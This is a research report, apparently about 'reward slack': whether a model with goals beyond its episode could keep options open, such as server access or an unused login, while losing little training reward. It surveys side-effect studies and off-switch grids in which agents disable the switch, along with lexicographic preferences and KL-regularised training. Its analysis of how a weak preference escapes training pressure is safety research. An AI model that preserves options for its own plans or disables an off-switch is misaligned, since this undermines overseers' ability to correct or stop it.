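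A penalty for effort, such as a penalty on each step, can discourage or favour keeping options open, depending on which solution takes more work. Preserving the option takes extra work in the box puzzle and the disk task, but sometimes it takes less, as when an agent leaves temporary files in place instead of deleting them.

### Do the tied solutions leave different things open?

All these counts are for solutions that earn the same reward. Reward slack also requires the solutions to differ in what remains possible afterwards, and the three tied routes in the box puzzle don't.

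In mathematics, slack is probably of little use to a model with a beyond-episode goal. A model can prove a result by algebra or by geometry, but either way it submits text, the checker reads the final answer and the episode ends. The four methods per problem earn equal reward, so they count as slack, but choosing one over another has no effect on the world after the episode.

Code is more promising because it stays in use after the task is over. The SymPy patch that skips a check, for example, will go on accepting bad input. But Wang and colleagues measured whether patches behave differently, not whether one leaves more options open than another.

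Research on maintainability comes closer, since code that is easy to extend leaves more options for later changes. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) describes a task in which an agent extends a small addition function over three rounds, first to whole numbers, then to decimals and finally to very large whole numbers. Of 23 agent configurations, 17 wrote a separate copy-pasted definition for every type of number. This solution and a better-structured design both pass all the tests, but most agents chose the one that is harder to build on and so leaves fewer options open. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which has agents repeatedly extend their own earlier code, also warns that pass rates can hold steady while the code gets harder to extend.

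Professional reviewers notice differences like these even when tests don't. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. About half of the contributions that passed the automated tests would not have been merged, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Reviewers are a noisy measure, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged. Their reasons for rejection included broken functionality as well as poor code quality, so the result mixes patches that were wrong with ones that worked but were poorly written.

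The most direct test is to give an agent a second task that builds on different solutions to the first. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) does this with chains of two contributions and finds that agents' code adds problems that compound as others reuse or extend it. Standard measures of code quality mostly don't explain the difference, which suggests that we have to try the second task to find out which options the first solution left open.

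*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes two cases in detail. In one, an agent first made a scheduling library work under a newer version of Python, then had to make it accept "sun" (for Sunday) as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' version of the first change. When it started from its own version, it failed 8 of 10 tests, because code unrelated to the task relied on names that its earlier change had left undefined. This is a clear example of one solution blocking a later change that another allowed, but it is an example of slack only if the agent's first change had passed its own tests. In the second case, the agent's first change had not passed its tests, so the two versions would not have earned equal reward.

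Agents that operate a computer can close off options more drastically. *OSWorld 2.0* includes checks for harmful side effects in some of its tasks. In one run, an agent saw that the machine had about 398 megabytes of free space but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing task, which filled the disk. In another, an agent uploaded a project and exposed a secret access key in one of its files. A reward based only on the finished work wouldn't distinguish these runs from more careful ones. These anecdotes show that such differences exist, but not how often a careful run and a careless run complete the same task.

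Solutions that complete the same task can earn different rewards if the reward function also scores side effects. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that no rubric can list in advance everything that might go wrong, and adds a separate check for side effects in the record of what the agent did. An agent that adds unrequested items to a shopping cart, for example, almost always fails the task. This check could help or hurt a solution that preserves options, depending on what the verifier counts as unrequested. A strict verifier might penalise an agent for deleting the only copy of a folder, but also for leaving an extra copy on a second drive.

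Only 0.8% of the actions that agents take appear to be irreversible, according to Anthropic research that the software vendor Cosmic summarises. A run of 100 actions would still include nearly one on average, though such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work. More importantly, the figure doesn't show whether the agents had an alternative. If the task is to send an email, for example, every solution includes an irreversible action. Reversible solutions can also differ a lot in how much work it takes to undo them.

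To test the argument, researchers would need to collect many solutions to the same task that earn the same reward, then measure how much each one leaves possible. The two-task experiments have nearly the right design, but they compare an agent's solution with a human's. Comparing an agent's passing solutions with one another would show how often equally rewarded solutions differ in what they leave possible. Counting the steps in each solution would show how much reward the agent would lose by keeping its options open under any given penalty on length.

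The choice of second task matters too. Maintainability studies use the next feature that the project's developers wanted, so they measure options useful to the owner. A solution can do well on that task and still close off options that a model with its own plans would need, such as access to a server.

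## Can a policy keep its options open only where this costs almost nothing?

The fourth step of the argument assumed that a model can confine its preference for open options to places where it loses little or no reward. How selective it is depends on the form of its preference. With a *lexicographic* preference, the model puts reward first and uses options only to break ties. With a *thresholded* preference, it gives up at most a set amount of reward for options. With a *weighted* preference, it values options on the same scale as reward, and gives up reward whenever the options gained are worth more than the reward lost.

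### Options as a tie-breaker

A lexicographic preference ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that under such a preference, the tiniest gain in the first objective outranks a large gain in the second.

A tie-breaker can still make a big difference. In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that crosses a slippery grid to reach a gem without falling into a hole. A standard planning tool found a strategy that has the best possible chance of reaching the gem but takes 345 steps on average. Another strategy has the same chance and takes 34. To find the faster kind, the researchers first delete every action that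 no optimal strategy uses, then minimise the number of steps with the actions that remain.

Some of the remaining actions make no progress towards the goal, yet a robot can repeat them forever without lowering its best possible chance of success. A second objective of speed rules out these loops, but one of keeping options open might favour them, because finishing the task often closes options. A model that broke ties one step at a time could then put off finishing indefinitely. A time limit prevents this, because waiting has a positive value gap once it risks missing the deadline.

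### Giving up a set amount

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that covers both the strict and the thresholded form. Let J₁ be a policy's expected reward and J₂ its score for keeping options open. With two objectives, the definition works as follows:

1. Start with all policies, and keep those whose J₁ is within ε of the highest J₁.
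2. Among these, keep the policies with the highest J₂.

The policies left after step 1 are the reward slack at tolerance ε, and those left at the end are *lexicographically ε-optimal*. Setting ε to zero gives the pure tie-breaker. With more objectives, each one except the last has its own tolerance, and each step compares policies with the best one left by the previous steps.

As in the box puzzle, a model whose tolerance is too small to take a detour every time can still take it occasionally. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) gives an example with two routes. The first costs 1 on the first objective and nothing on the second, and the other route is the reverse. With a tolerance of 0.3 on the first objective, a policy that always makes the same choice has to take the second route, which leaves the tolerance unused.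 The best policy takes the first route 30% of the time, which lowers the expected second cost from 1 to 0.7.

A threshold caps in advance how much reward a policy can lose. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) uses one to make agents less sensitive to faulty sensor readings while giving up at most ε of reward. With a weighted penalty, the size of the loss would have been known only afterwards.

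A cap is harder to apply one action at a time. One of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms accepts any action whose estimated value is within τ of the best. The losses can add up to τ/(1 − γ), which is 100τ when the discount γ is 0.99. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) start from a cap on the total loss and allow each step only (1 − γ) of it. This keeps the total loss within the cap but can be far too strict. In the discounted box puzzle, a total cap of 3 points becomes 0.03 per step. That rules out the detour, which loses 2.8 points in a single step, even though this loss is within the total cap.

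### A maze in which thresholds misplace the sacrifice

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show that limiting how much reward an agent may give up at each step also makes it give up reward in the wrong places. In their maze, an agent walks up from the bottom to a goal at the top. Its first objective is a discounted reward for reaching the goal, and its second is to avoid four rows of bad tiles. The first and last rows carry a penalty of 5, and the two middle rows carry a penalty of 4. By their count, walking round any row takes two extra steps, so a natural policy is to avoid the two worst rows and walk through the other two.

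For a goal reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, their formulas give these numbers:

| Row of bad tiles | Penalty | Value of going round | Reward lost by going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.895 | 0.0182 |
| Second | 4 | 0.914 | 0.0185 |
| Third | 4 | 0.951 | 0.0193 |
| Last | 5 | 0.970 | 0.0197 |

None of the following three kinds of rule can produce the natural policy. The first accepts any action whose value is above a fixed threshold. The threshold has to be 0.895 or lower for the agent to go round the first row, but then the rule also accepts every later detour. The second accepts any action that loses no more than a fixed amount compared with the best action. That amount has to be at least 0.0197 for the agent to go round the last row, which permits all the earlier detours too. The third limits the loss to a fixed percentage, and because every detour loses the same 2% of the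 value, it accepts either all the detours or none.

The rules fail because they are based only on the reward lost, not on how much each detour gains. A weighted preference uses both. With a weight of 0.0042 per penalty point, avoiding a bad tile is worth 0.021 in the outer rows, which is more than any detour loses, and 0.0168 in the middle rows, which is less.

A tolerance per step can also stop the agent from reaching its goal. In a smaller maze, Tercan and Prabhu show that an agent with a fixed tolerance can avoid a bad tile and still reach the goal only if the discount factor is below about 0.62. Typical values are close to 1. Their method avoids this problem in principle by adjusting the policy according to its effect on whole episodes. In a test where reaching the goal was the top priority, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. So a model can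 apply a threshold well, but training may not easily produce one that does.

### Putting a price on options

A weighted preference maximises J₁ + w·J₂, where w is how much reward the policy would give up for one more unit of options. If w is small enough, the result can be the same as tie-breaking. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition for language models that they train to be accurate and to show a second behaviour, such as brevity. They calculate how much weight the reward must give the behaviour for the best answer to be the one picked by behaviour first, with accuracy only breaking ties. In our case reward comes first and options break ties, so w must be smaller than the lowest ratio of reward lost to options gained.

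In the box puzzle, the detour scores 2 points less than the corner push but keeps 37 more positions reachable, so it loses about 0.054 points per extra position. The other routes lose more per position. A model that gives each extra position a weight below 0.054 points will therefore push the box into the corner, and the number of reachable positions will affect its choice only between routes that score the same.

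The match holds only for the best policy. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, except in degenerate cases, no single reward function ranks all policies in the same order as a lexicographic or thresholded preference does. The ranking of imperfect policies matters because training usually ends with one. A weighted preference will rank a policy higher for gaining many options at a tiny loss of reward, which a lexicographic preference never does.

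Fixed weights also can't always reproduce priorities that change with the situation. Wray and colleagues consider a driver who puts travel time first when alert and avoiding fatigue first when tired. A model would have priorities of this kind if its first priority was reward during training and keeping its options open afterwards.

### What a weak preference costs

If keeping options open can reduce reward by arbitrarily small amounts, a policy that places any positive value on options will sometimes lose reward. The loss is small, though, and shrinks faster than that value does. The derivation that follows is this report's own.

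Suppose a model repeatedly chooses whether to preserve an option. For each choice, let c be the reward of the best solution that doesn't preserve the option minus the reward of the best one that does. If c is positive, it equals the preservation cost, and if it is negative, preserving the option earns more reward. (The preservation cost as originally defined can't be negative, because it compares with the best solution of any kind.) The model values the option at w units of reward, so it preserves the option whenever c is at most w.

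A model that cared only about reward would preserve the option whenever c was negative. The two models therefore choose differently only when c is between 0 and w. If costs near zero have density f, meaning the share of choices per unit of cost, then

share of choices that change ≈ f·w,

average loss per choice ≈ ∫₀ʷ c·f dc = f·w²/2.

For example, suppose the reward lost by keeping an option open is spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1, so f is 5, and the model values each option at 0.01. It changes 5% of its choices and loses an average of 0.00025 of reward per choice. Over 100 choices, it keeps about five more options open and loses 0.025 of reward in total.

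The loss grows with the square of w because a weaker preference changes fewer choices and each change loses less reward. Reducing w to a tenth cuts the number of changed choices to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth. So if training allowed only a hundredth of the loss, the model could still make a tenth of the changes.

When solutions tie exactly, any positive w makes the model choose the option-preserving one, with no loss of reward. If a fifth of the choices in the example were exact ties and the rest were spread out as before, a w of 0.01 would change up to 24% of choices, for an average loss of 0.0002.

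*Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Kallus and Uehara, 2021) derives a similar square for learning errors. It studies a learner that takes the action with the highest estimated value. The learner tends to choose wrongly only when the gap in value between actions is small compared with its estimation error, so its mistakes are rare and each loses little value. Hu, Kallus and Uehara assume that the share of situations with a positive gap of at most δ grows no faster than δ^α, and show that the loss then scales as the error to the power 1 + α. They expect α to be 1 in most tasks with continuous situations, so the loss would scale as the square of the error. In a simulated task, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of data points n grew, although the usual analysis predicted only 1/√n.

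This depends on how often keeping options open would lose only a little reward. In the box puzzle, any loss is at least 1 point, so a weak preference for keeping options open affects only ties. If many of the possible losses are just above zero, a weak preference changes more choices and loses more reward in total, but never more than w on any one choice.

### The model has to estimate the cost

So far we have assumed that the model has the exact value of c. In practice it has to estimate how much reward each solution will earn, and the effect of its errors depends on whether they cancel out.

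Suppose the errors average zero, have a standard deviation of σ and are unrelated to the true cost. If costs are spread evenly over the relevant range, the average loss becomes f·(w² + σ²)/2. But a model that didn't care about options would lose f·σ²/2 from the same errors, so the preference for keeping options open adds only f·w²/2. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) gives the intuition that choosing the wrong action loses a lot of reward when the gap between actions is large, but a large gap is also easier to detect.

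Systematic errors are worse. If the model underestimates every cost by β, it preserves the option whenever c is at most w + β. The preference then adds f·β·w + f·w²/2 to the loss, and the first term shrinks only in proportion to w. In the example, a β of 0.05 raises this added loss from 0.00025 to 0.00275, eleven times as much. The damage can also fall mostly on one type of task. A model that overlooks time limits might assume that archiving on slow servers has no cost, and lose the full cost each time, however weak its preference is.

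A strict tie-breaker is especially hard to apply to estimated values, because two estimates are almost never exactly equal. Skalse and colleagues therefore use a small tolerance even in their strictly lexicographic algorithm. Their guarantee holds only if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two action values, which they say nobody can generally work out in advance. A realistic tie-breaker is thus a thresholded preference with a small threshold.

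Comparing solutions also takes computation. To decide whether to archive, a model has to think of archiving, predict how long it will take and compare the result with deletion. It might save effort with a rule of thumb, such as archiving whenever the second drive has room, but such a rule tends to fail in the same way each time. Planning across a whole episode can be harder still. Miura and colleagues note that finding the best non-random policy within a fixed budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. A weighted preference is easier to apply because the model can compare gain and loss at each choice without tracking the remaining budget, though training may still penalise the extra reasoning.

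### When keeping options open pays

Preserving an option can increase reward within the episode. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) attributes the value of flexibility to information that arrives later. For example, someone who expects to drive on treacherous mountain roads might buy a Jeep instead of a Cadillac. An AI agent might learn partway through an episode that the user has changed the task or that its first attempt has failed.

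If preserving the option loses k in reward when all goes well, and with probability q the agent later needs the option to save a reward of g, then

c = k − q·g.

In the disk task with a charge of 0.001 per command, archiving loses 0.002. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the user asks for one of the files before the episode ends, and that an agent without a copy then fails the task and loses a reward of 1. Ignoring the small charge for restoring the file, c is 0.002 − 0.01 = −0.008, so archiving earns more on average. The same is true whenever the chance of a request is above 0.2%.

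Where c is negative, training favours solutions that preserve the option, whatever the model's goals are. In the example where c ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, a model that cares only about reward already preserves the option in half of its choices, and the weak preference raises this to 55%. Keeping options open is therefore weak evidence that a model has a goal beyond the episode. A habit that training reinforced where c is negative might carry over to tasks where c is positive, and lose reward there.

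Ordinary rewards favour flexibility only if the agent sometimes uses it. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. They prove that a single reward function usually can't express instructions of this type, because they depend on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. Keeping a backup raises reward in training if some episodes require the agent to restore a file. Keeping an unused login active probably earns no reward in any episode, so to keep the login for later, a model would need a task where doing so lowered its reward very little or not at all.

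## What has keeping options open cost in experiments?

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers measured how keeping options open affected task reward as part of work on a different problem, making agents avoid *side effects*. These are damage that the reward function ignores, such as breaking a vase on the shortest path. One remedy was to reward agents for keeping options open, since an agent that has broken very little can usually still do a lot. The experiments therefore recorded both task reward and option preservation.

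Most of these agents received a bonus for preserving options or had to stay within limits that the researchers set. The results can show that an agent with a reason to look can find solutions that preserve options and lose little reward, but they can't show that an agent without the bonus would find or prefer those solutions. Tests of language models from 2026 come closer to that case, because some of the models had no incentive to preserve anything.

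### A penalty for changing what is attainable

Turner and two co-authors introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which lowers an agent's reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the reward as

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the task reward, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Qᵢ is the most the agent can expect to earn under the i-th of a set of other reward functions, each of which assigns a random number to every state.

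Suppose there are three of them, and doing nothing leaves the agent able to earn 10, 8 and 6. Pushing a box into a corner changes these to 10, 5 and 3. The changes add up to 6, a quarter of the original total of 24, so with the default λ of 0.67, pushing the box reduces the agent's reward by about 0.17.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids, including the box puzzle. An ordinary learning agent jammed the box in the corner, but the AUP agent didn't. Both earned the full task reward of 1 because these grids didn't deduct reward for each step. The only loss came from discounting. At their discount of 0.996, a two-step detour loses 0.8% of the best return, far less than the penalty in the example.

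Five random reward functions were enough to get this result in the box puzzle. Turner and colleagues think this suggests that actions that hurt one goal tend to hurt many. If so, a model could keep useful options open by preserving a few arbitrary ones, even if it can't predict what it will need later.

The agent stopped finishing its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't earn any reward under the other reward functions afterwards, and the penalty for finishing is λ. Its net reward for success is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. This is the loitering problem from the discussion of tie-breakers, except that here the agent gives up all of its task reward.

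### Whose options?

AUP penalises gains in what the agent can do as well as losses. In a grid called Correction, an off-switch ends the episode after two steps, before the agent can reach the goal, unless the agent disables it. Disabling the switch keeps every other goal attainable, so AUP treats it as a large change. The full version of AUP, which plans several steps ahead, left the switch alone and earned no reward.

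In Correction, a variant that penalised only losses disabled the switch. This variant is the better model of an agent that wants to keep its own options open. Such an agent gives up no reward in Correction, because the solution with the most reward also leaves it the most options. The full version gave up the entire task reward to stay easy to correct. The measured loss of reward from avoiding side effects can therefore be much larger than the loss from an agent's keeping its own options open.

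### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of levels based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, so a single disturbance can spread for a long time. Depending on the task, the agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbed them.

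A SafeLife level has billions of states, which makes random reward functions over individual states too hard to learn. So the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a small network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the only reward function besides the task's. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue it, then 3.9 million steps on the task with the penalty switched on. The baseline trained on task reward alone with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

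| Task | Task reward compared with the baseline | Side effects as a share of the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | Higher | 28% |
| Remove cells, easy | About equal | About 75% |
| Create cells, with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The last row shows that these differences in reward aren't preservation costs, which can't be negative. The experiment compared two trained agents, and neither was perfect:

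baseline's reward − AUP agent's reward = preservation cost + AUP agent's shortfall − baseline's shortfall,

where each shortfall is the distance from the best solution of that agent's kind. In the last row, the baseline's shortfall must have been the largest of the three terms. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning, since the AUP agent also learned faster than the baseline once it started on the task.

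The same complication applies to any model in training. If a preference for open options makes a task easier or harder to learn, the effect on reward could easily be larger than the reward lost by keeping options open.

The results also varied between sets of randomly generated levels. When Turner and colleagues tested a range of settings on new levels of the easy cell-creation task, the default settings earned 98% of the baseline's reward and caused just over half of its side effects, compared with 28% of its side effects in the main experiment. On the task with more green cells, where AUP earned less reward, its episodes lasted about 780 steps, compared with 472 for the baseline. Each AUP run also took 8 hours of processor time instead of 6, which the reward doesn't take into account.

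Caution can also be wasted. Another agent in the study was penalised for any difference between the current state and the starting one. It earned less than AUP on every task because, as Turner and colleagues point out, an agent can move a crate and put it back, so penalising the move protects nothing. On the task where cells appear at random, this agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. AUP could also be too cautious, and its agent stopped moving as λ rose above 0.5.

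### A bonus for tasks that come later

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues uses the score described earlier, the average discounted chance of reaching each possible goal, as a bonus. In their setup, the environment doesn't reset when the task ends, and an unknown second task may start from whatever state the agent left behind. The bonus is β times the agent's expected success at that second task. Of all the agents in these experiments, this one looks most like a model with a beyond-episode goal, although its training reward includes the bonus for the second task.

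Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.3 to 1,000, and kept the highest one that still let the agent earn its full task reward. This makes the experiment a direct test of reward slack: how many side effects can an agent avoid without giving up any task reward? ("Full" must mean before discounting, since the longer routes do delay the reward.)

One experiment compared an agent that calculated the value of future tasks exactly with one that used a small network to estimate it. The approximate agent was allowed to lose up to 10% of its task reward. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

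| Level | No bonus | Exact bonus | Approximate bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box puzzle | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two coins behind two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three coins behind three boxes | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The exact agent avoided every side effect on the levels where it could run. The approximate agent could give up more reward, yet it avoided only 88% of side effects on the simplest level and about 65% on the hardest. Its estimates therefore probably limited it more than the reward it had to give up to keep options open. A model can fail to keep its options open even when doing so loses no reward, because it also has to work out which solutions keep them open.

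In a fifth level, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. The agent with the plain bonus took a longer path to its goal to push the dish off the belt, since a future task might involve sushi and the bonus rewarded keeping options open regardless of whose they were. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by ignoring any future task that would have become impossible if the agent had done nothing. A model that preserved options for a project of its own would have no reason to apply that correction.

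### An allowance of lost reward

Instead of a bonus, an agent can have a thresholded preference, which lets it lose up to a set amount of task reward to avoid side effects. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) calls this allowance "slack", and it corresponds to the tolerance ε here.

In a longer journal article, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) calculate the smallest allowance that removes side effects altogether:

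1. Find the best expected reward for the task.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect, and find the best expected reward again.
3. Take the difference. If the task has become impossible, the allowance is infinite.

This is the preservation cost, with "causes no side effect" in place of "preserves an option".

They tested the method in simulations of driving and box pushing on 15×15 grids. The driver can move fast at a cost of 1 or slowly at a cost of 2. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which is worse if pedestrians are nearby. If the quickest route takes 20 moves and crosses two puddles, slowing down for both raises the cost from 20 to 22, so the driver needs an allowance of 10%. In the tests, the smallest sufficient allowance was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost.

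Saisubramanian and colleagues then gave agents between 40% and 100% of that smallest sufficient allowance. Side effects tended to fall as the allowance grew, while performance on the task hardly changed. A partial allowance still gave some protection, which fits the earlier argument that even a weak preference can keep some options open. But these agents had feedback on which actions caused damage, and those that learned from poor feedback did worse.

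An allowance can also make an agent more cautious than is worthwhile, because the agent will use as much of the allowance as it needs for even a small improvement. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of an agent that could reduce its side-effect penalty to 3 with an allowance of 25%. If the agent has an allowance of 50%, it will use the extra 25% to remove the last 3 units of penalty.

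Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, let a person change the agent's surroundings as well. In the driving simulation, raising the agent's allowance from 0 to 25% of its best value again reduced side effects. In the box-pushing simulation, the agent had no allowance, but a person who had seen at most five examples of its behaviour could choose a change, such as putting a protective sheet over a rug, that prevented the damage without altering the agent's best route. The agent therefore lost no reward by avoiding the damage, though someone else had to provide the sheet.

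The one demonstration on a physical machine is in *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022), where a household robot had to reach a goal, monitor its surroundings and avoid a certain region, with monitoring as the top priority. With no slack on monitoring, the robot incurred a penalty for entering the region, but with some slack it went around the region and still headed for the goal. Simulations in the same paper showed the same pattern. When the goal had top priority, allowing slack on it improved the other two objectives.

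### Language models with no bonus

Those agents were all small programs built for one kind of puzzle. More recently, Gallego had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, plan routes through DeepMind's safety grids. Each model received the instruction "Navigate to the target efficiently" and a description of the grid and its rules that didn't mention safety. Some agents kept that instruction throughout. Others rewrote it after seeing how much reward they had earned. A third group did the same but also saw a warning whenever an action had been dangerous.

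In the box puzzle, Gemini jammed the box in the corner every time unless it received warnings. With the fixed instruction, Claude sometimes gave up 2 points to take a detour that kept options open, even though nothing rewarded it for doing so. Its median run had two corner pushes and one detour in three episodes, for an average of about 44.3 points instead of 45.

This is weak evidence of a preference. Each condition had only three runs of three episodes, and the detour may have been ordinary variation in planning. However, the instruction to be efficient discouraged detours, so a neutral instruction might have produced more of them.

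When Claude rewrote its instructions after seeing only its reward, the median run had three corner pushes out of three. One of the rewritten instructions was "Never move away from the goal's direction." When both models also saw warnings, they usually took the detour and earned 43. Gallego changed only the models' instructions and not their networks, so this isn't evidence about what training would do, but it does show that language models can find the detour, which gives up little reward, once they have a reason to.

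The off-switch grid resembles Correction. One tile has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, and pressing a button disables that tile. Going straight to the goal takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing stops the agent. Pressing the button on the way takes 12 steps and earns 38. Without warnings, Claude consistently went for the button. If an interrupted episode earns nothing, the direct route averages 21 points, so Claude's choice earned more reward on average and also kept it able to act. Gallego's scoring shows a loss of 4 points instead because it leaves out interrupted episodes.

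Keeping options open also earned more reward in a grid with an item marked W on the direct path. Picking up the item gives 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random, an effect left out of the description. The direct path earns about 1 point, and going around the item earns 44. Agents with fixed instructions kept walking into it, while those that could learn from reward alone switched to the detour after one round. These agents learned to preserve their control from the ordinary reward, without a bonus or any concern about later episodes.

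### Where the reward went

Agents lost reward mainly because they took extra steps to do the job less destructively, turned down a shortcut, or were cautious to no purpose. The table gives each loss as a share of the best task reward, or of the baseline's reward where researchers compared trained agents. Negative figures mean that the more careful agent earned more.

| Cause | Experiment | Study | Share of task reward lost |
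|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps | Box puzzle, 1 point per step | Gallego | 4.4% |
| Extra steps | Box puzzle, discount of 0.996 | Turner and colleagues | 0.8% |
| Extra steps | Box and coin levels, exact bonus | Krakovna and colleagues | 0% before discounting |
| Extra steps or slower driving | Smallest allowance that prevents all side effects | Saisubramanian and colleagues | Typically up to 15% of task cost |
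| Forgone shortcut | Forbidden tile, nobody watching | Gallego | 12.8% |
| Forgone shortcut | Off-switch left alone in Correction | Turner and colleagues | 100% |
| Wasted caution | Penalty weight above 1 | Turner and colleagues | 100% |
| Unclear | SafeLife, default settings in the second test | Turner and colleagues | 2% |
| Unclear | SafeLife, cells appearing at random | Turner and colleagues | −11% |

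The forbidden tile is in a grid where a supervisor is present in half of the episodes and deducts 30 points from any agent that steps on the tile. When the supervisor is away, an agent earns 47 points by crossing the tile and 41 by going around it. Crossing the tile doesn't remove any options, but the reward calculation is the same as for a shortcut that would.

Agents that took extra steps or passed up shortcuts mostly lost between 0 and 15% of their reward. A pass-or-fail check with a generous time limit would remove many of these losses, as it does in the box puzzle. Losses from wasted caution depend more on the agent. The agents that lost all their reward this way had incentives strong enough to outweigh the task, which a model that puts reward first wouldn't have. Such a model is more likely to lose reward by misjudging which options are at risk, as the approximate future-task agent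 did.

The low figures also reflect how researchers chose the environments. The vase has a clear path round it, and the box puzzle has a free cell to the right of the box, because a test of whether an agent avoids damage needs a way to avoid it. Saisubramanian and colleagues made some box-pushing grids in which every route to the goal crossed a surface that the box would damage. No finite allowance could prevent all the damage in these grids, so they gave the agents 15%, with which the agents could reduce it.

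## Which of several equally rewarded solutions does training settle on?

When a solution that keeps options open earns exactly as much reward as one that closes them, the mixture of the two that the model ends up with depends heavily on how often it produced each before training. Training may keep that starting ratio or exaggerate it, depending on the update rule and on whether developers penalise the model for drifting from its reference policy.

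Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model given the disk task deletes the folder in 30% of attempts, archives it in 20% and fails in the other 50%. Deleting and archiving both earn a reward of 1, and failing earns 0. Archiving therefore makes up 40% of the successes.

### Training with a penalty for drift

The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref). It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the current policy π produces, and it is zero only when π matches the reference policy π_ref. Training with the penalty maximises

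J(π) = average reward under π − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. Without the penalty, every mixture of passing answers is equally good. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that π* also gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference policy could produce.

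Z cancels when we compare two answers. If archiving earns c less than deleting, then

π*(archive)/π*(delete) = π_ref(archive)/π_ref(delete) · exp(−c/β).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work through what this ratio implies. With an exact tie, c is zero and the old ratio survives, whatever the value of β. Archiving was 40% of successes before training and is 40% afterwards. With a near-tie, the ratio shrinks by a factor that depends only on c/β:

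| Cost c | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |

So β determines how large a loss of reward has to be to make archiving much rarer. At β = 0.01, archiving falls from 40% of successes to 38% if it earns 0.001 less reward, and to 20% if it earns 0.01 less. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β, and at that value even a loss of 0.01 all but eliminates archiving.

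Developers can directly control training slack by adjusting β. If two solutions start out equally common, the best policy loses at most about 0.28β of reward by sometimes choosing the lower-reward one, because it seldom chooses a solution that gives up much more than β.

A higher starting frequency also acts like a reward bonus. A solution that was 100 times as common as its rival under the reference policy can earn β·log 100, or about 4.6β, less reward and still end up equally common. At β = 0.01, that difference is about 0.046.

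Some training code penalises KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead, sometimes by accident. Equally rewarded solutions still keep their original probability ratio, but a large loss of reward changes the ratio less. In the disk example with β = 0.01, losing 0.1 in reward multiplies the ratio by about 0.03 instead of 0.00005.

### Training often misses this optimum

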